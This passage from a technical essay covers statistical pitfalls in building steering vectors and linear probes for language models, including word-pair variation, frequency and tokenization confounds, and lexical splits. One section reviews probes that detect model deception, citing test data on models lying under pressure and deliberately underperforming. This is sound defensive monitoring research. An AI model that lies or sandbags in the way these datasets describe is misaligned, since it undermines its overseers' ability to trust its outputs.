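A set of 1,000 text pairs made from ten word pairs estimates $\delta$ about as well as 28 text pairs that each have a new word pair and a new sentence.

Recombining the same words into more pairs doesn't reduce the error. Ten positive and ten negative adjectives make 100 possible pairs, but the average over all 100 is the mean of the ten positive words minus the mean of the ten negative words, so the error is the same as for ten pairs. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out, the average does not depend on which text is paired with which. When words recur, $K$ should be the number of pairs that can be formed without using any word twice.

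The ratio $L^2/|\delta|^2$ will differ between properties, layers and token positions. A researcher can estimate it from a pilot dataset, in which the word pairs should appear in different sentences. The average dot product between the mean difference vectors of two different word pairs estimates $|\delta|^2$, because the pairs' peculiarities are unrelated and cancel. To estimate $|\delta|^2 + L^2$, the researcher splits each word pair's sentences into two halves, takes the dot product of the two halves' mean difference vectors, and averages over word pairs. Both quantities will probably be smaller at a full stop than at the adjective, but only their ratio affects $K$.

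### Clark's fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells an illustration that Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter tests a group on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another uses different words and finds that people spell the verbs significantly better. Both results may well replicate with new participants if each experimenter keeps the same words. The mistake is to treat the words as fixed, as though any other nouns and verbs would have given the same result, when they are a sample from a larger population.

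Ball and colleagues found the same sensitivity in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They asked it to count how often one word appeared in a list that randomly mixed two words. With 20-item lists, it was right 48.2% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error would be about four points. That margin accounts for variation between random lists but not for the choice of words, so Ball and colleagues conclude that it is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

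Ignoring this variation can produce many false findings. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words and found that tests allowing for only one source of variation could, in extreme cases, give false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, studied the equivalent problem in brain imaging, where researchers show the same few faces or words to many people. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, an analysis that allowed for this variation gave a smaller standardized effect than the standard analysis. The reduction averaged 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the standard analysis more overconfident. Carrier sentences are equivalent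 to participants here, so testing four word pairs in a thousand sentences gives a very precise result for those four pairs only.

The repeated units can be something other than words, such as speakers. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) builds emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. Directions for two emotions looked more alike when both came from the same speakers than when they came from separate groups of speakers, and the shared voices accounted for roughly a third of the apparent similarity.

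Psycholinguists now usually handle this problem by fitting a model with crossed random effects. "Random" means that the model treats the words as a sample and estimates how much they vary. "Crossed" means that members of one sample can be paired with any members of another, as when every participant sees every word, or every word pair appears in every carrier sentence. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends these models over the older practice of running one test across participants and another across words. Researchers have also begun using them to evaluate language models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) argues for them in a re-evaluation of a maths benchmark, and *DEPART* (2026) fits one to the scores of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages.

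### Intervals over words

A direction has thousands of entries, so a full random-effects model of it is cumbersome. Resampling is simpler and rests on the same idea:

1. Draw $K$ word pairs at random from the $K$ in the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the sentences of each word pair drawn.
3. Recompute the direction, and whatever number one wants to report about it.
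4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual sentences instead would leave every word pair in nearly every draw, and the interval would be far too narrow. Suppose a finished probe gets 80% of 1,000 test examples right, with ten word pairs in 100 sentences each. Treating the examples as independent gives a margin of about 2.5 points. But if accuracy varies between word pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is $15/\sqrt{10} \approx 4.7$ points and the margin is over 9. These figures are made up, but a spread of that size would not be surprising if the probe works for some words and not others. In this case one resamples the test words without retraining the probe, and the test words should not be ones the probe was trained on.

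If "good" appears in several word pairs, those pairs should be resampled together. If all the word pairs share the same few carrier sentences, the sentences should be resampled as well. When each text pair has its own word pair and its own sentence, resampling words and resampling sentences are equivalent. Westfall and colleagues make the corresponding point about brain imaging, where the standard analysis is correct if every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli. With only four or five word pairs, the interval will be unreliable and probably too narrow, and no method of calculation can make up for having so few words.

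Logistic regression has no error formula as simple as the one for averages, but the resampling works the same way, since it only requires refitting the probe on each draw.

### What more words cannot remove

So far $\delta$ has stood for the target, but it includes everything the word pairs have in common, whether or not the researcher intended it. Averaging removes what is specific to each word but keeps the context-free meaning the words share. Even averaging over a thousand adjectives therefore cannot separate praise for the meal from the presence of a pleasant word.

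The same goes for accidental differences between the two lists. Suppose that a tenth of $L^2$ in the example, 7 units out of 70, is the same for every word pair because the negative words are all rarer than the positive ones. Adding word pairs then reduces only the other 63 units. The cosine with the intended effect reaches 0.72 at 100 word pairs, compared with 0.96 without this bias, and can never exceed 0.73. In a large dataset, even a small bias can make up most of the error, because averaging over many words has removed most of the rest. Resampling over words won't reveal the bias, because every sample contains it.

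Word frequency is a likely source of such a bias. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examines the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. In all twelve models studied, a single direction accounted for most of the variation in log token frequency, from about 75% in Pythia models to 92% in one Llama model. This result applies directly to the static embedding of an edited word only in models that use the same matrix for input and output. However, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens also have shorter embeddings than rare ones. A list of common positive words and rare negative ones could therefore add a frequency component to every difference vector.

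The number of subword tokens can also differ systematically. If the positive words are single tokens and the negative ones split in two, every pair shifts later tokens by one position, and the activation at the end of the edited word comes from a whole word in one text and a fragment in the other.

Negating prefixes cause both problems. Pairs such as "honest" and "dishonest", "kind" and "unkind", or "fair" and "unfair" are convenient because their members are so similar in meaning, but every negative text then contains a prefix that no positive text has, and often an extra token. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, found that language models can on the whole reliably recognise the meaning of negation by prefix or suffix, even though their tokenizers often split words in places that make no linguistic sense. So the model probably represents "unkind"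 as a negated word, and a direction built from these pairs may detect negated adjectives in general, including "unbiased" and "unharmed".

### Measuring and matching the two lists

A researcher can check for all three differences before running the model at all.

| Difference | How to measure it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Look up both words in a large corpus, take logarithms, subtract within each word pair and average over the pairs | Choose word pairs so that the average is close to zero |
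| Subword tokens | Run the model's own tokenizer on each word as it appears in the sentence, including the space before it | Keep only word pairs with equal counts, ideally one token each |
| Negating prefixes | Count them in the positive and the negative list | Use unrelated opposites ("cruel" for "unkind"), or add pairs where the positive word has the prefix ("unforgettable" and "forgettable") |

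Frequency doesn't have to match within every word pair. If its effect on the activation is roughly proportional to log frequency, a pair whose positive word is ten times as common as the negative one cancels a pair whose positive word is ten times as rare. The mismatch then counts towards $L^2$, where averaging can reduce it. Token counts are best matched within each pair, because a difference shifts the positions of later tokens.

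Researchers often call the two lists matched if a significance test finds no significant difference between them. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016) show in *A common misapplication of statistical inference* that this is a mistake. A significance test concerns the population the words came from, but only the words in the lists can bias the experiment. Suppose the positive words in ten pairs are on average three times as common as the negative ones. If the ratio varies a lot between pairs, the test may well be non-significant, but the direction still includes the full threefold difference. It is better to report the average difference.

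Sassenhagen and Alday recommend putting the unwanted variables into a regression. For difference vectors, one can average over each word pair's sentences and fit

$$\bar d_k = \delta_0 + b_1 x_{k1} + b_2 x_{k2} + \dots + \text{error}$$

separately for each entry of the vector. Here $x_{k1}$ might be the difference in log frequency for word pair $k$ and $x_{k2}$ the difference in token count. The intercept $\delta_0$ estimates the difference vector for a word pair that matches on all of these variables, and one uses it in place of the plain average. Baayen advises keeping numerical variables as numbers, so log frequency should go in as it is and not as "common" or "rare".

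Each added variable makes the intercept less precise, so a regression on ten word pairs can include only a few. The pairs also have to vary. If the positive word is more common in every pair, $\delta_0$ is an extrapolation to a kind of word pair that the dataset doesn't contain. If every negative word begins with "un-" or "dis-", the prefix difference is the same for all $K$ pairs and no regression can separate it from the intended property, so the researcher has to find different words.

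## Changing the edited words and comparing the directions

If a direction encodes dishonesty and not just the words "honest" and "deceptive", rebuilding it from "truthful" and "lying" should give nearly the same direction. This test requires little more than a second list of words, but deciding how similar the two directions must be is harder.

### Building the direction twice

1. Write at least two sets of word pairs for the property, with no word in more than one set. Assign the pairs to sets at random, so that one set doesn't end up with all the food words.
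2. Put each set into different carrier sentences from the same pool.
3. Build a direction from each set, at the same layer and position.
4. Compute the cosine between the directions.
5. Use each direction as a probe on the same test texts, and compare both the accuracies and the scores of individual texts.

The sentences have to differ because shared sentences would raise the cosine by themselves. Overlapping edited words raise it more. If "honest", "deceptive" and "sarcastic" make equally large and unrelated contributions to an activation, then "honest" minus "deceptive" and "honest" minus "sarcastic" have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain "honest".

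With disjoint sets, the cosine has a convenient interpretation. The errors in the two directions $A$ and $B$ come from unrelated words and sentences, so they are roughly perpendicular, and the dot product of $A$ and $B$ is about $|\delta|^2$. If each set has $K$ word pairs in $N$ sentences each, then

$$\cos(A,B) \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{|\delta|^2 + L^2/K + E^2/(KN)} \approx \cos^2(A,\delta)$$

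A cosine of 0.5 between $A$ and $B$ therefore implies that each direction is closer to $\delta$ than to the other, with a cosine of about 0.71. Averaging $A$ and $B$ doubles the number of word pairs and gives a direction closer to $\delta$ than either. If $r$ is the cosine between $A$ and $B$, the squared cosine between their average and $\delta$ is $2r/(1+r)$, which gives a cosine of 0.82 when $r = 0.5$.

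The fifth step is there because cosines and performance can disagree. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the test activations. The correlation between two probes' scores is

$$\frac{A^\top \Sigma B}{\sqrt{(A^\top \Sigma A)(B^\top \Sigma B)}}$$

This is a cosine that gives more weight to dimensions in which the test texts vary more. Two probes whose ordinary cosine is modest can rank the texts almost identically if the texts vary mainly along the component the probes share.

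In at least one case, cosine similarity and performance went together. Fabien, at the organisation SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in the model GPT-J using sentences that differ in words like "she" and "he", and measured how far a direction controlled the model's predictions by exchanging only the part of the activation along it. At layer 7, methods seemed to work better when their directions had a higher cosine similarity with the best one, which also worked on French sentences. An ordinary linear probe did almost as badly as the plain difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". Fabien also warns that a direction that works at the first or last layer is probably just swapping tokens. In a later note Fabien was less enthusiastic, because the best method did much worse on web text with automatically swapped pronouns and names.

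### A ceiling and a floor

Even with the same words, two directions from different sentences will not match perfectly. The cosine between them is the ceiling, and the cosine between different word sets needs comparing with it and not with 1. The earlier example based on grammatical classes ($|\delta|^2 = 8$, $L^2 = 70$, $E^2 = 126$) gives these values with 50 sentences per word pair:

| Word pairs per set | Same words, new sentences (ceiling) | Different words | Each direction's cosine with $\delta$ |
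|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A researcher who checked only new sentences would think all three datasets excellent. Splitting a dataset randomly can lead to the same mistake. *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes several diagnostics for directions made from minimally edited texts. One is to split the text pairs randomly into halves, derive a direction or subspace from each half, and check whether they agree. If the dataset reuses word pairs, though, the same words appear in both halves, and the comparison measures only the ceiling. Splitting by word pair avoids this. Sood also suggests comparing directions from different templates, which tests the carrier sentences in the same way.

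The floor is the cosine to expect when two sets share nothing relevant. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, but this is too low to serve as the floor, because word swaps of any kind may shift activations along some of the same dimensions. A better floor comes from control edits, which change a word without changing the property, such as "tasty" for "delicious" or "revolting" for "disgusting". The researcher builds directions from these edits in the same way and computes their cosines with the direction under test.

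Synonyms have no natural positive and negative member, so the order needs a rule. If it is random, the result is a reference for word swaps in general. If the commoner word always comes first, the result is a frequency direction, which is useful for detecting a frequency mismatch between the positive and negative lists. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, included 32 pairs of commoner and rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible", in a study of Meta's LLaMA-2. The differences within these pairs pointed in a common direction, and by the ordinary dot product this direction also overlapped with those of many concepts unrelated to frequency. So the floor can be well above zero. (The example also shows how hard it is to find exact synonyms, since "terrible" is worse than "bad".)

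A stricter control edit changes a different property but keeps the contrast between good and bad words. For an honesty direction, the edit could replace "kind" with "cruel". If the honesty direction is as close to the resulting kindness direction as it is to a direction from a second list of honesty words, it may encode little more than approval and disapproval. Sood recommends this type of comparison between concepts and also suggests checking whether a pair's position along the direction correlates with changes in length, sentiment or topic.

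The ordinary cosine is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Park and colleagues point out that a model's output probabilities depend only on the dot products between its final activation and the rows of the unembedding. Multiplying every row by an invertible matrix and every final activation by the inverse of its transpose would therefore change the angles but not the probabilities. They propose measuring similarity between rows or their differences, $u$ and $v$, as $u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the rows over the vocabulary. With this measure, unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary dot product gave broadly similar results in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma-2B. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the geometry Park and colleagues report also appears where it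 should not, which is another reason to run control edits. The ceiling and the floor have to be computed with the same measure as the comparison.

### Leaving out one word pair at a time

With too few word pairs for two good sets, one can compare each pair with all the others. Park and colleagues did this for 27 concepts, with between 4 and 63 word pairs each. For each pair they averaged the differences of the remaining pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto that average:

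$$s_i = d_i \cdot \frac{\bar d_{(-i)}}{|\bar d_{(-i)}|}, \qquad \bar d_{(-i)} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i} d_k$$

They computed both the dot product and the length with their own inner product. Leaving the pair out matters because an average that includes the pair will resemble it. If $K$ pairs had nothing in common, each would still have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ with their average, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.50 for four.

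As a baseline, Park and colleagues projected the difference between the two words in each of 100,000 random pairs onto each concept's direction. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the concept's own pairs aligned with the direction substantially better than the random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

The same check works on activations if one first averages each word pair's difference vectors over its sentences. A pair with a low or negative projection is worth examining because it may not mean what the researcher assumed. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) notes that "king" and "queen" could stand for male and female, for words beginning with k and q, or for neighbouring playing cards. Adding the pair "actor" and "actress" rules out the letter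 and card interpretations.

However, Park and colleagues took their differences from the unembedding, which has one fixed vector per token, whatever sentence the token appears in. Differences between words alone passed the check for 26 concepts, so passing it isn't evidence that a direction encodes a property of a passage.

### Concepts without an opposite

Some concepts don't come with a word to subtract. Lee and colleagues give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, to which a definition by opposing pairs does not naturally extend. One common solution is to ask the model about the word of interest, ask it about a list of other words, and subtract the average activation for the list:

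$$v_C(x) = h(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} h(y)$$

Researchers use vectors like this to test whether a model can report a concept they have added to its activations. The vector depends on the list $C$ as well as on the word $x$. Replacing $C$ with another list $C'$ shifts every concept vector by the same amount, the average for $C$ minus the average for $C'$. If $C$ contains mostly concrete nouns, for example, the vector for "justice" will include whatever distinguishes abstract words from concrete ones. The average is probably fairly stable for a hundred randomly chosen words but may not be for a handful of hand-picked ones. We can again check this by rebuilding the vector with a second list that shares no words with the first.

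### Seed words in measurements of bias

Researchers studying social bias in static word embeddings faced this problem earlier. They define a direction with seed words, such as "she" and "he" for gender, and measure where other words fall along it. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 papers and found that researchers rarely compared alternative sets for the same concept.

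They trained embeddings on reviews of romance books and on reviews of history and biography books, and measured how close various published sets of female words were to a vector for unpleasantness. The results were consistent across sets for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so whether the two genres appeared to differ in how negatively they portrayed women depended on the set used.

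They also measured how far apart a direction placed its two seed sets. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction and compared the sets' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. Family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. Another published pair of gender lists, with words such as "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" on the female side, scored 0.375.

*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction of this work, likewise found that the same bias measurement gave different results with different authors' seed sets for one category. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) cites earlier evidence that using different gender pairs, or capitalising the target words differently, can change the direction as well as the size of bias scores.

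The results also depended on how the words were paired. With the usual gender pairs, a single direction accounted for much of the variation among the difference vectors, but when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled which female word went with which male word, no direction stood out. With words for social class, shuffling produced a more dominant direction than the intended pairs did. Pairing therefore affects methods that, like Sood's, take the main axis of variation among the differences. It doesn't affect a difference-in-means direction, though that direction still depends on which words are used.

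### Wording or kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues varied the words on a larger scale in their deception probes. They trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and rules for which tokens to average over. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance. An analysis of variance then estimated how much of the variation in AUC each choice accounted for:

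| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training replies | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged over | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The examples came from an existing dataset and eleven new ones, which ranged from numerical comparisons to chains of cause and effect. One of the new datasets contained only the control tokens of the chat format and no facts.

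The instruction pairs are of two main types. Thirty-four are framing variants, which keep the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty but express it in different ways. They describe what the model is, assign it a role, give it a direct order, repeat a short sentence several times or are a paragraph long. In eight of these pairs, the two instructions differ in exactly one word, such as "accurate" and "inaccurate", and in five of those eight the dishonest word has a negating prefix. The other 23 pairs come from a taxonomy of deception. Sixteen cover specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and white lies, and seven are controls that cover behaviours that are not deceptive, such as joking and role-play.

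Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are different kinds of deception, and that the instruction determines which kind of deceptive intent the probe learns, while the facts are only the content. Across ten test datasets, a probe trained on a standard honest-or-deceptive pair had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single taxonomy probe averaged 0.721, and picking the best one for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one dataset, where models face pressure to lie about facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

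The other explanation is that the probes are sensitive to wording. Here the edited words are in the instruction and the facts are part of the carrier. A probe that encoded only the wording of its instruction would therefore also vary greatly with the instruction and hardly at all with the facts, so the 70.6% fits both explanations equally well.

Other results suggest that wording is not the whole explanation. Scores from the probes for six of the kinds, including evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97, although their instructions share few words. Natarajan and colleagues also generated test data for each kind, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked in the top three of 16 for eight kinds, compared with about three kinds expected by chance. But the deceptive replies in these tests came from a model that had been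 told to bluff or forge, so a probe that encoded the topic of forgery could also do well.

The control probes formed a separate cluster, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.84 between them. Natarajan and colleagues take this as validation that the deception directions are meaningful. It shows that not every pair of contrasting instructions leads to the same direction, but one would also expect instructions about joking to form a separate cluster if the probes encoded the wording. The control probes' AUC on the deception datasets would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it. If a probe for joking reached 0.65 there, the standard probe's 0.689 would be unimpressive.

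To separate the two readings, one would write several instruction pairs for each kind of deception, with as few words in common as possible. With $m$ wordings per kind, the variance between the kinds' average scores is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{kind}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{m}$$

The taxonomy has one wording per kind of deception, so it shows only the sum of the variance due to kind and the variance due to wording. With several wordings per kind, the spread within each kind estimates $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$, and subtracting this from the total estimates the variance due to kind. The 34 framing variants already hold the kind roughly constant, so the variance among them would give a first estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}$. Rewording could also help show why the concealment probe did best on a dataset of deliberate underperformance. If the kind of deception explains this result,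 probes built from five rewordings of the concealment instruction should all do well on that dataset. Their rankings should vary widely if the result depends on the particular words.

### Rewording a question that both classes share

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found much less sensitivity to wording. After a model's reply, they asked it a follow-up question and trained a probe on the activation at its yes-or-no answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, in about 30 open models. The median was 0.82 when they asked whether the model had lied, and 0.79 both when they asked whether it had been honest and when they asked whether its answer was truthful. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst wordings was at most 0.04 for half the models. It was 0.10 or more for five, including DeepSeek-V3.2, where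 accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.87.

This is consistent with the result of Natarajan and colleagues. The same follow-up question comes after lies and honest replies, so its words are part of the carrier and a probe cannot use them to predict the label. Rewording the question is more like changing the training facts than changing the instruction pair. Cooney and colleagues also trained a new probe for each question, so similar accuracies don't show that the directions are similar. Testing each probe on the other questions would be stricter. An honest model says "no" when asked whether it lied and "yes" when asked whether it was honest, so a probe that relied on the answer word would fail when trained on one of these questions and tested on the other.

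Another of their experiments comes closer to changing the edited words. They replaced the training instructions of a standard honest-or-deceptive probe with the more varied ones from Natarajan and colleagues. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, but accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B and rose from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen 3.6 27B. Gains in some models offset losses in others, so anyone who plans to monitor a particular model should repeat the comparison in that model.

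### Word lists that agree for the wrong reason

An accidental difference between the positive and negative words also raises the cosine between directions from disjoint sets of word pairs, even though it makes each direction worse. In the earlier case, 7 of the 70 units of $L^2$ came from rarer negative words. With 50 word pairs per set, this bias raises the cosine between the two directions from 0.85 to 0.92 and lowers each direction's cosine with the intended effect from 0.92 to 0.70.

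Control edits can catch this bias. In the example, a direction made from common and rare synonyms would have a cosine of about 0.66 with the biased directions, far above any reasonable floor. Synonyms can't catch a bias from context-free meaning, because they preserve that meaning. For example, "delicious" and "tasty" are both pleasant words, so swapping them doesn't vary pleasantness, which the researcher would need to do.

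A list with "delicious" and "superb" and another with "charming" and "exquisite" could thus give almost identical directions, with a similarity well above the floor and close to the ceiling. Both directions could still score "Nobody could call the meal delicious" as praise. Likewise, the direction from "honest" and "deceptive" should agree with the one from "truthful" and "lying" if the model represents only that the conversation mentions dishonesty. Detecting this requires a test that keeps the words the same and changes the property, such as giving a model the same persona in conversations where it lies and where it tells the truth.

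## Testing on words the probe never saw

One can train the probe on some of the edited words and test it on the rest, instead of building a second direction from other words. In this kind of division, called a lexical split, no edited word occurs in both the training and the test set. A probe that has learned only that "delicious" is positive and "disgusting" is negative will do no better than chance on "superb" and "revolting".

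### Why a random split fails

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random fifth of the examples. Suppose a dataset puts each of 20 word pairs in 50 carrier sentences, which makes 1,000 text pairs. A given word pair is missing from the training set only if all 50 of its text pairs land in the test set, and the chance of that is about $0.2^{50}$, or one in $10^{35}$. Even with five sentences per word pair, the chance that any of the 20 is missing from the training set is under 1%.

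A random split shows whether the probe works in new carrier sentences. But a probe that has memorized a list of 40 words can score just as well as one that tracks sentiment.

### How many words a linear probe can memorize

Forty words is a very short list for a linear probe. An affine classifier, which computes $w \cdot h + b$, can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions. To see why, take $d+1$ points, append a 1 to each and stack them as the rows of a square matrix $M$. Write $y$ for the list of labels, each $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier gives every point exactly its label if

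$$M \begin{pmatrix} w \\ b \end{pmatrix} = y$$

General position here means that the rows of $M$ are linearly independent. $M$ then has an inverse, so a solution exists for any labels. A probe on 4,096 dimensions can therefore give arbitrary labels to 4,097 words, and 39 dimensions are enough for 40 words.

Above $d+1$ points, a linear classifier can no longer fit every labelling, but at first it can still fit most of them. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that it can fit half of all labellings of $2(d+1)$ points, which is 8,194 words here. People are therefore unlikely to write enough word pairs to make memorization impossible.

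The memorized labels carry over to new sentences only if the probe's output also doesn't depend on the carrier. If the activation is roughly the sum of a carrier part and a word part, and again assuming general position, such a probe exists as long as the number of words plus the number of dimensions along which the carriers vary is at most $d+1$. This condition is easier to meet when all the carriers follow one template, because they then vary along few dimensions.

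More flexible probes can memorize far more. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) studies probes that are polynomials in the activation, with linear probes as the simplest case. A quadratic probe on 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients. In one experiment, quadratic probes with 1,830 features trained on 4,000 examples had an AUC of at least 0.995 on the training data but only 0.82 to 0.87 on test data. For linear probes on the same inputs, training and test AUC differed by at most 0.01.

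Nothing adjusts a difference-in-means direction to fit the labels, but the words that went into the average still have an advantage over new ones. As before, write $\delta$ for the shared effect and $L^2$ for the mean squared length of the word-pair effects. With plenty of sentences, the average dot product between a word pair's difference vector and the direction is

$$|\delta|^2 + \frac{L^2}{K} \ \text{ for the } K \text{ training pairs}, \qquad |\delta|^2 \ \text{ for a new pair.}$$

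The extra term appears because each training pair's own effect makes up $1/K$ of the average. In the earlier example with $|\delta|^2 = 8$ and $L^2 = 70$, a direction made from one word pair separates that pair by 78 units. A direction made from ten word pairs separates each of them by 15, and one made from fifty separates each by 9.4. All three directions separate new pairs by 8, but testing on a random split gives the larger figure for training pairs.

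### Lexical memorization

Computational linguists ran into this problem when they tried to detect hypernyms, which are words for a more general category, as "animal" is for "dog". Their classifiers received the static embeddings of two words and decided whether the second was a hypernym of the first. Omer Levy and colleagues argued in 2015 that such classifiers mostly learn a property of one word (recounted in Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan, 2016, *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*). If the training set pairs "dog", "cat" and "cow" with "animal", all labelled as positive, the classifier may accept anything paired with "animal". Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorization and proposed the lexical split to prevent it.

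Shwartz and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on a dataset of 70,679 word pairs. For the lexical split they had to discard every pair whose words fell into different sets, which left 28,295. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of detected hypernyms that are correct with the share of true ones that the method finds:

| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on the two static embeddings | 0.746 | 0.637 |
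| HypeNET, using text that connects the two words | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| HypeNET with static embeddings added | 0.901 | 0.700 |
| SLQS, a formula with no trained weights | 0.589 | 0.464 |

Adding static embeddings to HypeNET, their own system, raised its score by 0.14 under the random split and by only 0.04 under the lexical one. This is what one would expect if much of the benefit came from recognising particular words. However, the score of SLQS fell by more than that of the embedding classifier, and SLQS cannot memorize words, because it has only a threshold and the number of contexts to tune. The test sets of the two splits contain different word pairs, and the lexical one was apparently harder for other reasons too. Shwartz and colleagues themselves attribute HypeNET's drop to overly general patterns and not to memorization. (HyperLex, a later collection of word pairs that people rated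 for how far one is a type of the other, also comes with both a random and a lexical split.)

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016) repeated their experiments in *Hypernyms under Siege* with a lexical split of four datasets and found no dramatic decrease in scores. They suggest that the large drops Levy and colleagues reported may have come from small training sets. Levy and colleagues discarded about half of the pairs and divided the rest equally between training and testing, whereas Shwartz and colleagues discarded about 30% and used roughly 90% of the rest for training.

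Yet their classifiers had not learned the relation between the two words either. In a separate test, they expanded one dataset with 139 mismatched pairs, such as "rifle" with "animal" and "salmon" with "weapon". The best classifier labelled 121 of them as hypernyms, and its average precision among the 100 top-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575. *Hypernyms under Siege* proposes that such classifiers learn which regions of the embedding space contain typical hypernyms. A classifier trained on "device" can then recognise "appliance" as a hypernym in the test set without having memorised it.

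### How to make the split, and how it leaks

For one-word edit pairs, the procedure could go like this:

1. List the edited words and reduce each to its lemma, or dictionary form, so that "lie", "lied" and "lying" become one entry. Ignore capitals and leading spaces.
2. Link any two words that form a word pair, share a lemma or a stem, or are near-synonyms.
3. Treat all words connected by links, directly or through other words, as one group. Divide the groups into folds of similar size.
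4. Give each fold its own carrier sentences, and check that these don't contain edited words from other folds.
5. Use one fold for testing, another for validation and the rest for training.
6. Rotate the folds until every word has been in the test set once.
7. Report the accuracy for each word pair as well as the average.

Splitting a vocabulary by token can put the same word in both the training and test sets, because "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a leading space can be separate tokens. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained linear probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of the unembedding in Pythia-160M. When they split by token, 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the training set. Keeping variants on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841, and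 in Pythia-1B the drop was 0.060. One small category, with 24 tokens from 14 lemmas, fell to 0.500, which is chance, so the probe had only been recognising variants of its training words. The researchers grouped tokens by spelling, ignoring capitals and spaces, which leaves "dog" and "dogs" in separate groups, so a stricter grouping might lower the scores further.

Both words of a pair belong on the same side of the train/test split, because a probe trained on only one of them can still order the pair correctly. If "delicious" is in the training set and "disgusting" is not, the probe can succeed by giving "delicious" a high score.

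Words that recur in several pairs can end up in both the training and test sets. In another experiment, He and colleagues used questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and kept both orders of the same two numbers in the same fold, but 64 could still appear in the training set with a different partner. Probes on three tasks of this kind scored 0.86 to 0.89 on activations from an untrained model, which could not compare numbers. He and colleagues think the probes learned a value for each number from its token. The same can happen if "good" is paired with "bad" in one fold and with "evil" in another. Keeping pairs linked by shared words in the same fold, even when the link is indirect, prevents this. If a common word links most of the list into one large group, it is better to drop some of its pairs.

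Word fragments shared between training and test pairs are another source of leakage. If many negative words begin with "un-", the probe can recognise the prefix on a word it has never seen. Putting all pairs with that prefix in one fold keeps the prefix out of the training data when that fold is tested.

Near-synonyms have no clear boundary, since all words that praise food are somewhat similar. One option is to link words whose static embeddings have a cosine similarity above some threshold. Another is to leave them unlinked and check whether accuracy on a held-out word depends on its similarity to the closest training word.

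The validation set needs its own words because researchers use it to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights). Shwartz and colleagues found that when the validation set shared words with the training set, tuning favored memorization and worsened results on the test set, which shared no words with the training set.

### Twenty word pairs in five folds

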